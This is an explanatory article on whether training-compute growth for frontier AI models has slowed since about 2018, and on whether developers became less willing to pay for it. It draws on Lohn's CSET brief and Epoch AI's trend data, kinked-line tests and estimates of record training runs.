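# Has compute scaling slowed among the largest AI models, and have companies become less willing to pay for it?

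## What does it mean to say that AI scaling has slowed?

Scaling, in artificial intelligence (AI), means making models more capable by using more computing power to train them. Much of the field's progress over the past decade came this way. Andrew Lohn (2023) argued in *Scaling AI* that scaling had begun to slow among the largest models. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University where Lohn was a senior fellow, published the paper as a policy brief in December 2023.

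Lohn argued that the cost of training had probably already slowed the growth of the very largest models considerably, that companies seemed more reluctant to raise their spending, and that users showed some preference for smaller models even when larger ones were free to download. The evidence was a statistical test for a change in the growth rate of training compute, an estimate of how little extra performance each additional dollar would buy, and download counts from Hugging Face, a public repository of models. Lohn worded the claims cautiously throughout and had no doubt that larger training budgets would keep producing better models.

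The brief was for policymakers, who in 2023 faced calls for a six-month halt to further growth, tighter controls on selling AI chips to rival countries, and publicly funded computing centres. Lohn pointed out that many of these proposals assume that extra computing resources will by themselves bring substantial progress. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* adds that officials dividing a budget between computers and research need to know how much computing matters. Whether AI scaling has slowed depends a good deal on which quantity one measures, and for which models.

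### What happens in a training run

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters. During a training run, the model predicts text or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly each time to reduce the error. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a large run processes trillions of them.

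Researchers measure the work in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on ordinary (floating-point) numbers, and a model's training compute is the total FLOP in its final training run. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use a common approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four to work out the correction. Lohn gives 1.27×10^26 FLOP for training a trillion-parameter model on a generous amount of data. Dividing this by six trillion gives about 21 trillion tokens.

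Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the main public database of training runs, estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5×10^26 FLOP to train its Grok 4 model. One Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so it would need about 16,000 years to do that much computation at peak speed. A hundred thousand H100s would need about two months at peak speed, and longer in practice, because real runs reach only a fraction of the peak.

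Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict huge quantities of text, images or audio, which gives it a broad base of knowledge. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training then adapts the model to particular uses. Developers may train it further on selected examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answers, so no human has to judge them.

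Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. It does not count towards training compute, but it uses the same kinds of chips. Some recent models, called "reasoning" models, need a lot of inference compute because they write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step takes computation.

Pre-training once made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI, so using pre-training compute as an estimate of the total made little difference. That estimate has become less reliable as developers have put more compute into reinforcement learning and into generating training data with other models.

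The answer also depends on which models one counts. A frontier model is one of the largest by training compute at the time of its release, though studies use different cutoffs. A developer's flagship is the most capable model it offers. A model trained with more compute need not be more capable. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more training compute than most leading models of its time but did not clearly outperform the best of them. The trend among the largest training runs can therefore differ from the trend among the best products.

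### Four quantities that can move separately

People who say that AI is "getting bigger" may mean the number of parameters in a model, the compute used to train it, all the compute a developer uses for research and development, or the industry's spending on data centres. These often rise together, but they do not have to.

Parameter count is the measure that can most easily change independently of the others. Google's Chinchilla, which Lohn dates to 2021, had only 70 billion parameters but performed better than earlier, larger models because Google trained it on more data. Trillion-parameter models had seemed imminent before Chinchilla, but the best models that followed it often had fewer parameters than their predecessors. Lohn concluded that training compute was a better measure than parameter count.

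Training compute can also rise while the parameter count stays the same. Lohn estimates that a trillion-parameter model would have cost about $25 million to train under the recipe developers followed before Chinchilla, and about $650 million under Chinchilla's. The second model would be trained on far more data and would be much more capable.

R&D compute is all the compute a developer uses to create models, including experiments, synthetic data, failed or unreleased models, and final training runs. It can grow even when a new flagship model takes less compute to train than the last one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than its immediate predecessor because new post-training methods let a smaller model do better. Over the same period, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was clearly rising,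 from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, although the exact sums are uncertain because they rest on press reports of the company's finances.

This is possible because final runs take a small part of the R&D compute budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, it gives 22.6% and 12.3%, based on figures both companies disclosed when they went public. If the share is about 10%, a company could double its spending on final runs and, with no other changes, its total R&D compute spending would rise by only about a tenth. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

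A developer's total computing bill is larger still because it also includes inference for customers. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. That sum alone is weak evidence of the size of any one training run.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and the chips inside them. Epoch AI reported that AI capex was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026. Capex can rise even if the best-known developers' training runs don't get larger, because most AI chips are used by others. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists an estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of global AI computing in 2025. In September 2025 Epoch AI observed something close to this, with construction continuing while the training compute of the best models grew more slowly than expected. Training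 runs can also grow for a time while capex stays flat, if a developer uses a larger share of existing chips.

### How to read a growth rate

Training compute has grown so fast that analysts describe it by multiplication. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a growth factor of 5× per year for frontier language models since 2020. The same rate has two other common forms. One is the doubling time, which for a growth factor g is

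12 months × log 2 ÷ log g

With g = 5, the doubling time is 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.699, or 5.2 months. Growth can also be expressed as the number of orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, gained in a year. This is the base-10 logarithm of g, so 5× per year is 0.7 orders of magnitude. At that pace, a ten-thousandfold increase, or four orders of magnitude, takes a little under six years.

| Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over three years |
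|---|---|---|---|
| 6× | 4.6 months | 0.78 | 216-fold |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 125-fold |
| 4× | 6.0 months | 0.60 | 64-fold |
| 2.5× | 9.1 months | 0.40 | 16-fold |
| 2× | 12 months | 0.30 | 8-fold |

Small differences in annual growth compound quickly. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence range of 4× to 6× a year for the trend since 2020, and after three years the high end yields more than three times as much compute as the low end. A modest slowdown could fall within that range and go unconfirmed for some time.

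In this debate, "slowing" means that the computing power used to train the largest models is still growing, but by a smaller factor each year. CSET summarized Lohn's finding by saying that computing power for these models was "climbing at a reduced rate". On a logarithmic chart, growth by a constant factor appears as a straight line, and a slowdown appears as a bend to a line that still rises but less steeply.

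For example, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6× per year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× per year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Growth has slowed markedly, but the absolute increases can still get larger. If a quantity starts at 1 and grows 6×, it gains 5. If it then grows 2.5×, from 6 to 15, it gains 9.

Compute and spending also grow at different rates, because chips improve. The computing performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising by 3.5× per year while training compute is rising by 5×. A company could keep its chip spending flat and still train with more compute each year, as long as performance per dollar kept rising. Lohn's statements about compute and about companies' willingness to pay therefore need separate tests.

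### Why forecasters watch compute

A future model's training compute is easier to anticipate than its capability, because compute depends on chips, electricity and money, which companies must arrange in advance. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that research groups usually make forecasts by recording how compute, efficiency and test scores have grown and extending the trends. Regulators also use training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) call compute the best proxy available before release for a model's potential capabilities.

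On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP barely beat random guessing. Above that level, *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. However, newer models beat older ones trained with the same amount of compute, and the data left out many of the top performers because their compute was unknown.

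Mertens and colleagues studied 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They separated the effect of compute from the effects of techniques that spread across the field, techniques particular to one company, and traits specific to individual models. A tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Among the top-scoring models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance.

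Across all 809 models, though, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. The two results are compatible. Smaller models differ greatly in how well their developers build them, and even two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40. Among the top models, training compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period, which far outweighed these differences. Compute is therefore a good predictor of how much the best models will improve, but it is a poor way to tell which of two ordinary models is better.

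*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best score that developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of the six tasks studied, that compute almost entirely determined the best score, and the relationship stayed fairly stable over time.

Most of this evidence concerns pre-training, where the link between compute and capability was always strongest. Erben and colleagues warn that this link has weakened as more of the gains come from other stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that recent improvements come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when models are used. Forecasters have responded partly by also counting the compute that developers use for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model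 based on this wider measure, in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete.

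## Did the growth of training compute slow between 2010 and 2024?

The training compute of the largest models grew more slowly after about 2017 or 2018 than it had earlier in the decade. Most analysts who have checked agree on this, but it took them years because very few models are that large and the measured growth rate depends heavily on which ones they count.

### A trend too steep to last

The first widely used measurement was OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a May 2018 blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that later writers usually call "AI and Compute". They collected about 15 well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, starting with AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that made deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) popular. AlphaGo Zero, which Google's laboratory DeepMind trained in 2017 to play the board game Go,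 used the most compute. Training compute rose 300,000-fold between the two systems, doubling every 3.4 months. That is about 11.5× per year, which OpenAI rounded to ten.

Few developers reported how many FLOP they used in training, so Amodei and Hernandez estimated the number in two ways. Where a paper described the model fully, they counted the operations needed for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed efficiency, usually a third. For AlexNet the two methods gave 4.7×10^17 and 5.0×10^17 FLOP. The pair aimed to be within a factor of two or three of the true figure. That is accurate enough to measure a 300,000-fold rise, but errors of that size matter much more over two or three years.

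They attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. They expected cost to limit the growth eventually. But the largest training runs at the time used hardware that had cost only a few million dollars, and they thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

The trend in OpenAI's chart stopped almost immediately after 2018. Alex Lyzhov added newer models to the chart in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) and found that training compute had doubled less than once in the three years from 2018, after doubling about ten times in the three years before. Lyzhov estimated that OpenAI's GPT-3, the language model that used the most compute in 2020, took only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Returning to the trend line would have required a model with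 roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost $200 million to $1.5 billion.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a CSET brief with the same title as OpenAI's post, argued that rising costs, a limited supply of AI chips and the difficulty of coordinating thousands of processors would end the trend within a few years. They calculated that if the trend continued, a single model would cost more than the annual output of the US economy by 2026 or 2027. They also thought the slowdown might already have begun. GPT-3 had needed about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days (one is 8.6×10^19 FLOP), while the trend line was at 20,000 when it was released. At 3.4 months per doubling, GPT-3 was about eight months behind. Nvidia had estimated that a trillion-parameter model would take 42,000 petaFLOPS-days, which would have put it a year behind if it had been released in October 2021. This evidence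 was thin, since one of the two models did not exist, but like Lyzhov's count, it suggested a slowdown.

### One trend or two

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, February 2022) presented a much larger dataset of 123 notable systems going back to 1952 and divided the history into three eras. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with improvements in computer chips. From 2010, it doubled every 5.7 months for most models, growing 4.3× per year. In late 2015, large companies began to release models that used at least a hundred times as much compute as others of the same year. Training compute for these very large models grew more slowly, doubling every 9.9 months, or growing 2.3× per year.

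The paper also explains why OpenAI found such fast growth. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the years OpenAI had covered, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4, so Amodei and Hernandez had measured their period correctly. But that period ended just as a handful of very expensive projects began using far more compute than everything else, and a single trend line through both groups rises steeply. Epoch AI's summary of the same research, *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), adds that many analyses built on OpenAI's figure had probably overstated the pace by about a factor of two.

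The data could show a single trend that slowed after 2017, or a sudden rise in funding that lifted a few company projects onto a separate, higher trend with its own growth rate. Sevilla and colleagues preferred the second reading because it better predicted the years after 2017 and because companies had clearly started to spend far more. On that reading, OpenAI's extraordinary rate partly reflected a one-time jump, so nobody should have expected it to continue.

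The researchers cautioned that the apparently slower growth in training compute among the very large models might be noise. They had 16 such models, and the doubling time could plausibly have been anywhere from 7.7 to 17.1 months. They had also picked out these models by eye, then chosen a statistical cut-off to match, though other reasonable cut-offs gave similar rates.

### Lohn's test for a kink

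Lohn returned to the question in December 2023 with a newer version of the same dataset and a formal test. The first step was to discard every model that had used less than 10% of the compute of the previous record holder. Lohn then compared two descriptions of the models that remained. With C for training compute and t for the release date, they are:

straight line: log C = a + b × t

kinked line: log C = a + b × t until a break date T, then a + b × T + c × (t − T)

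The kinked line has two extra adjustable numbers, the break date T and the later slope c. With more freedom it will always fit at least as well as the straight line, even if nothing changed and the data are merely uneven. A fair comparison has to charge for the extra freedom, and statisticians use "information criteria" to do that. The two that Lohn used are

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

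where k is the number of adjustable values, n is the number of models in the data, and L measures how probable the observed data would be if the line were correct. A lower score is better. The Akaike criterion (AIC) charges a fixed price for each extra value, while the Bayesian criterion (BIC) charges more as the dataset grows, so the BIC is harder on complicated descriptions in all but the smallest datasets.

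The kinked line scored much better than the straight line on both the AIC and the BIC. Using the AIC, Lohn put the chance that the straight line was the better description at one in fifty million, which corresponds to a gap of about 35 points. The BIC gap was 32 points. On the scale Lohn used, a gap below 2 is meaningless and one between 5 and 10 is strong evidence.

These numbers are less conclusive than they look. They show only which of two shapes describes the data better, so both could be poor descriptions. The results also depend heavily on which models are included. Most importantly, the line bends around 2017 and then runs straight to 2023. The test therefore supports a single slowdown followed by steady growth, but it doesn't support Lohn's statement that growth "appears to be slowing".

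Lohn also pointed to the growing time between OpenAI's GPT models, which was about 250 days from the first to the second, 500 from the second to the third, and 1,000 from the third to GPT-4. Longer gaps don't necessarily mean slower growth, because the increase in compute from one model to the next can also get larger. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 took 3×10^23 FLOP and GPT-4 took 2×10^25, about 67 times as much. Over roughly 1,000 days, that is growth of about 4.5× per year, no slower than the frontier as a whole. Compute for the GPT series grew faster at first, but the series had only five models by 2024, so its overall growth rate is very uncertain.

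### Epoch AI's reply

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 models released since 2010, compared with 98 in the 2022 paper. It also used a simpler definition of the frontier, counting a model if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. The training compute of these models grew 5.3× per year from 2010 to May 2024.

However, a kinked line again fit them better than a straight one, with growth slowing to 4.2× per year after about 2018 (90% confidence range 3.6× to 4.9×). Epoch AI left AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master out of that comparison because it considered them atypical. The BIC gap was 21 points without these two systems and 38 with them, so Lohn's 32 falls in between. Epoch AI also drew 1,000 random resamples of the data to check whether a few models were responsible for the result, and the kinked line fit better in every resample.

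A different check gave weaker support for the kink. Epoch AI fitted lines with and without it to nine-tenths of the data, used them to predict the remaining tenth, and repeated this until it had predicted every model's compute once. Without the two AlphaGo systems, adding the kink reduced the average squared error only from 0.53 to 0.51. The kink is probably real, but a line without it predicts the compute of individual models almost as well.

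Growth in language models' training compute also slowed, but later. The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5× per year between June 2017 and May 2024, far faster than that of AI models in general. Language models had started from a low base, and developers were rapidly scaling them up to match the largest systems in other fields. When Epoch AI looked only at the ten largest language models at each date, it found that growth had slowed to about 5× per year from mid-2020, close to the release of GPT-3. By then language models had caught up, and from that point they followed nearly the same trend as frontier models. Epoch AI's current figure of 5× per year, based on the five largest language models, also starts in 2020.

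Training compute for the top models at individual companies grew at similar rates, by 5.3× per year at OpenAI, 4.9× at Google DeepMind and 7.1× at Meta. All three estimates cover several years and have wide margins of error, especially OpenAI's, which ranges from 2.5× to 10.2×.

### Why the choice of models changes the answer

The growth rates in these studies range from 2.3× to more than 11× per year. Much of the spread comes from how each analyst defined the frontier.

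| Models counted | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| About 15 well-known results that used a lot of compute | 2012–2018 | 11.5× |
| Models far above the average of their time (the 2022 cut-off) | 2015–2022 | 2.3× |
| The same cut-off, with the data available in 2024 | 2010–2024 | 3.7× |
| Ten largest at release, one rate throughout | 2010–2024 | 5.3× |
| Ten largest, after a kink, AlphaGo systems included | 2018–2024 | 3.3× |
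| Ten largest, after a kink, AlphaGo systems left out | 2018–2024 | 4.2× |
| Ten largest, after a sudden jump, AlphaGo systems left out | 2018–2024 | 4.8× |
| Ten largest language models, after a kink | 2020–2024 | 5.0× |

The third and fourth rows use the same database and cover the same years, so the rise from 3.7× to 5.3× comes from the change of rule alone. The older rule compares each model with the average of others from around the same date, while the newer one compares it with the largest models so far. The newer rule's exact cut-off matters much less, since Epoch AI got between 5.1× and 5.5× with every cut-off from the top five to the top twenty models.

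AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero have an outsized effect on the estimated trend because they appeared around the time growth may have slowed. AlphaGo Master, released in January 2017, used about 22 times as much compute as any model before it, and AlphaGo Zero doubled that within the year. Both learned mainly by playing simulated games, and most of their compute went into generating those games. Including them raises the end of the earlier trend line, which makes it steeper, and the start of the later one, which makes it flatter.

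The measured growth rate depends on the starting model. Epoch AI estimates that training Google's Gemini Ultra (December 2023) took 5×10^25 FLOP, which implies growth of 4.3× per year since GPT-3 (May 2020). Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3 took 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero (October 2017). If so, AlphaGo Zero took about 2×10^23 FLOP, and growth from it to Gemini Ultra was only about 2.5× per year.

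Lohn's filter is more vulnerable to this problem than a top-ten list. After AlphaGo Zero set its record, a model had to use at least a tenth as much compute to be included. For the next few years that threshold was above 10^22 FLOP, which excluded many models that would have been near the frontier a year earlier. In a top-ten list, one extreme system takes up one place and doesn't affect the other nine.

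Leaving out the AlphaGo systems is a judgement call. They were real training runs that a company paid for, but almost nobody built on that approach at that scale in the following years, and they are of little use for forecasting the size of the next language model. Epoch AI's 4.2× is the better estimate for that purpose. The 3.3× figure is right for the narrower question of how fast the most compute used for any AI system grew.

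The break date is also uncertain, with a plausible range of October 2016 to August 2019. The later growth rate is an average over the years after the break, so an early break includes both the AlphaGo surge and the quiet years that followed, while a late one leaves mostly GPT-3 and its successors. The later rate also depends on whether the two parts of the line have to meet. It is 4.2× if they do and 4.8× if analysts allow a sudden jump between them, because the jump accounts for some of the change that would otherwise appear as a difference in slope. For Google DeepMind's models alone, the same data give a recent rate of 3.5× without a jump and 5.2× with one. Epoch AI said that neither its growth rates nor its break date was robust.

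### What the difference amounts to

From 2010 until GPT-3, the training compute of frontier models grew 6.9× per year. That period includes about two years after the break, so the rate before it was probably higher. Over five years, growth of 6.9× per year multiplies compute by about 15,600, while 4.2× per year multiplies it by about 1,300. The slower rate therefore produces one-twelfth of the compute, and reaching the same level takes about 21 more months. That delay matters when forecasting when a model of a given size will arrive, even though the slowdown looks slight on a logarithmic chart.

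Epoch AI also tested the rates by "retrodiction", or predicting something that has already happened. It started from GPT-3, at 3×10^23 FLOP, and projected the compute of the largest model at the release dates of GPT-4, 2.8 years later, and Gemini Ultra, 3.5 years later. At 4× per year, for example, compute grows by a factor of 4^2.8, or about 49, in 2.8 years, reaching roughly 1.5×10^25 FLOP. The table adds the two faster rates.

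| Growth from GPT-3 | March 2023 (GPT-4) | December 2023 (Gemini Ultra) |
|---|---|---|
| 4× per year | 1.5×10^25 | 4×10^25 |
| 5× per year | 3×10^25 | 8×10^25 |
| 6.9× per year | 7×10^25 | 2.6×10^26 |
| 11.5× per year | 2.8×10^26 | 1.6×10^27 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the actual model | 2×10^25 | 5×10^25 |

GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra both fall between the 4× and 5× projections. Projecting from the growth rate before GPT-3 overestimates GPT-4's compute by a factor of more than three and Gemini Ultra's by about five, while OpenAI's 2018 rate overestimates Gemini Ultra's by about thirty. The 4× and 5× rates come from data that include both models, so this is not a strict test. Someone with data only from before GPT-3 would have had to choose between about 3× for notable models in general and 7× for the frontier. Epoch AI thought even that range was reasonably consistent with what happened, but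 it is too wide to be very useful.

### Did cost cause the break?

The kinked-line test cannot confirm Lohn's view that rising costs and diminishing returns slowed the trend, because it uses only dates and FLOP. Any other cause of a slowdown around 2017 would have produced the same result.

The timing also fits Lohn's explanation poorly. According to OpenAI, the hardware for the largest training runs as of 2018 had cost single-digit millions of dollars. Lohn's figures on diminishing returns come from GPT-4, which cost about $100 million and came out five years after the bend. Record-setting runs did not keep getting more expensive in between. Sevilla and colleagues collected rough outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3, even though GPT-3 used somewhat more compute by Lyzhov's count.

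Developers also kept accepting rapidly rising costs for the largest models after the break. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of training the ten most compute-intensive models at each date has grown 2.4× per year since 2016, or more than thirtyfold every four years, counting energy and a share of the hardware's price. Because the estimate starts in 2016, it cannot show whether spending grew even faster before the break.

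Epoch AI suggested another explanation, that the early growth was a period of catching up. In the early 2010s researchers ran smaller experiments than the available hardware allowed. When they found that deep learning improved with scale, they could expand very quickly by using more existing chips. Past about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which take longer to get. Epoch AI was not confident in this account, but OpenAI's description of the period fits it well. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight graphics chips, and large projects from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100, which a laboratory could get with a modest purchase.

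Sevilla and colleagues listed other possible explanations for the slower growth they saw up to 2022: the global chip shortage, the engineering needed to split one model across many processors, limited budgets, and large models that companies had not disclosed. The chip shortage began only in 2020, so it could have contributed to the slowdown but could not have started it.

Cost explains why the earliest growth rate, 11.5× per year, had to end. Lohn and Musser calculated that a model on OpenAI's trend line at the end of 2021 would have cost more than $450 million to train, even at low prices. GPT-4, released more than a year later, cost less than a quarter of that. But that doesn't show that cost was also holding back the later growth of 4× or 5× per year.

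### Was growth still slowing in 2023?

Lohn believed that growth was slowing, and took OpenAI's statement that it was not yet training GPT-5 as a further sign. Epoch AI accepted that growth had slowed earlier but saw no evidence of a further slowdown since then. It recommended 4× to 5× per year as the starting point for forecasts unless a new bottleneck appeared.

The data available at the time favored Epoch AI's view, because GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra both used about as much training compute as a steady trend since 2020 would have predicted, but the evidence was limited. For notable models released after February 2022, Epoch AI's best estimate of growth was 4.4× per year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5× to 11.8×. That range is consistent with both a severe new slowdown and a return to the pace of 2018.

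## Have the largest training runs kept to the trend since 2024?

The largest training runs nearly kept to the trend until July 2025. The training compute of the largest known model grew about 4× per year between GPT-4 and Grok 4, at the low end of the range Epoch AI recommended to forecasters in 2024. There are no firm figures for the leading models of 2026, because their developers publish almost nothing about training compute. The hardware they have described suggests that the largest runs are still growing, but by less than 5× per year.

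### The record up to Grok 4

Gemini Ultra set a record of about 5×10^25 FLOP in December 2023, which stood until xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. Grok 3 took about 3.5×10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, or seven times as much, which is about the increase that growth of 5× per year would produce over those 14 months. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 ten days after Grok 3, at about 2.1×10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 set the current known record of about 5×10^26 FLOP in July 2025.

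GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke OpenAI's pattern. Epoch AI points out that each earlier whole-numbered GPT had taken roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 2×10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern, but it very likely took less than GPT-4.5.

The table compares the compute estimates with a projection like Epoch AI's, but starting from GPT-4 instead of GPT-3 and now growing 5× per year. The estimates for the two 2026 models are much rougher than the others, and their derivation comes later.

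| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | 5× per year from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2×10^25 | 2×10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5×10^25 | 6.5×10^25 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5×10^26 | 4.5×10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1×10^26 | 4.7×10^26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10^26 | 8.4×10^26 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Probably below GPT-4.5 | 9.5×10^26 |
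| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | About 1.3×10^27 | 3.7×10^27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Perhaps 0.8×10^27 to 3×10^27 | 5.3×10^27 |

Grok 4 is about 40% below the trend line, which puts it four months behind the trend. The compute estimates are too imprecise to call that a slowdown. Epoch AI grades each estimate in its model database as "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", meaning it should be within a factor of 3, 10 or 30 of the true value, respectively.

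Epoch AI's figures have also changed. An older Epoch AI list of models above 10^25 FLOP has Grok 3 at 4.6×10^26, which would put it right on the 5× line, and GPT-4.5 at only 6.4×10^25, less than a third of the newer figure. The newer figure for GPT-4.5 fits better with other accounts. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, for example, the blogger tmychow treats it as known that GPT-4.5 took ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute.

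### The best models used far less compute

Three developers released leading models within ten days of each other in February 2025. Training Grok 3 took about 17 times as much compute as training GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 took 10 times as much. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 3.3×10^25 FLOP, only 1.6 times as much as GPT-4, which was then almost two years old.

Like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI. It also gives OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as an example. A threefold increase over that period is growth of less than 1.6× per year. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the most compute-intensive models, which were often not the best ones, grew about 5× per year over the same period.

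Very few training runs sustained the faster trend. By Epoch AI's estimates, the five largest models in July 2025 were Grok 4, Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth and Gemini Ultra. The last two had each used only about 5×10^25 FLOP, and Gemini Ultra was already 19 months old. Only xAI and OpenAI had trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP. Without xAI, GPT-4.5 would have been the largest model, and growth since GPT-4 would have been about 3.2× per year.

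The list may be missing some models. Epoch AI's older list includes a speculative estimate of 1.5×10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with a likely range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26, which would make it the fourth largest. Even with Opus 4 included, the trend among the largest runs depended heavily on one company's willingness to build very large computing clusters and use them to train single models.

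Lohn's claim was about the largest models, and the evidence goes against any further slowdown among them up to mid-2025. But the training compute of the best available chatbots hardly grew over those years, even as the chatbots improved.

### Extending the line to December 2026

If training compute had grown 5× per year since GPT-4, the largest run would have reached about 8×10^27 FLOP by early December 2026. Epoch AI's range of 4× to 6× per year gives 3.5×10^27 to 1.6×10^28. In a September 2026 summary of its findings, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, a sixteenth of the central projection. Estimation error could not easily explain a gap that wide. If no developer had exceeded Grok 4 by December, growth since GPT-4 would have averaged only 2.4× per year.

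The pause is not unusual in itself. By December 2026, Grok 4 had held the record for the largest known training run for 17 months. Gemini Ultra had held it for 14 months before Grok 3 caught up with the trend in one jump. Because the record rises in steps, how it compares with the trend depends heavily on the date of measurement.

Epoch AI's trends dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, still gives growth of 5× per year. This doesn't contradict the lack of a new record, because the rate is an average since 2020 and a year of little growth at the end would change it only slightly. The dashboard may also contain few models from 2026. It puts total growth since 2020 at about 10,000-fold, which at 5× per year would take 5.7 years, from January 2020 to September 2025. The total is a round number, so this is only a hint that recent models are missing. The 5× figure is therefore weak evidence that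 the trend continued through 2026.

Epoch AI's published table of compute estimates also ends in September 2025. Its last entry is Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 1.5×10^25 FLOP. The table leaves out any model without a compute estimate. The full database has continued to grow, and it held more than 3,700 models when Epoch AI updated it on 24 November 2026. Epoch AI generally aims to add major models within two weeks of release, so those released since September 2025 are probably in the database but lack compute estimates.

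Counting large models runs into the same problem as looking for the largest one. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, or about 10 if investment was lower than expected. The published table lists three such models. Some of the shortfall could be real, but the projection covered only models whose compute Epoch AI could estimate, and few frontier models now meet that condition.

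### Why there are so few estimates for newer models

Like OpenAI in 2018, Epoch AI prefers to estimate training compute from a model's design and data or from the chips and time used to train it. When a developer reveals neither, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's test scores, using the amount of compute other models needed to get similar scores.

Epoch AI checked the test-score method on models whose compute it already knew, hiding each model's compute in turn and estimating it from the other models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6×10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1×10^24.

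Reasoning models made this method much less useful, because part of their score comes from extra inference compute. Better training methods cause a similar error. Epoch AI's older list therefore gives no training compute estimate for o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Epoch judges that all four probably passed 10^25 FLOP. Including these four, 8 of the list's 33 models have no estimate.

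The estimates are also more precise for some companies than for others. None of the models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google on that list has a high-precision estimate. Grok 2 and Grok 3 do, because xAI and Musk talked openly about their chips and training times. That makes xAI's runs easier to recognise as records. A larger run at Google, which had ample hardware, could have gone unnoticed.

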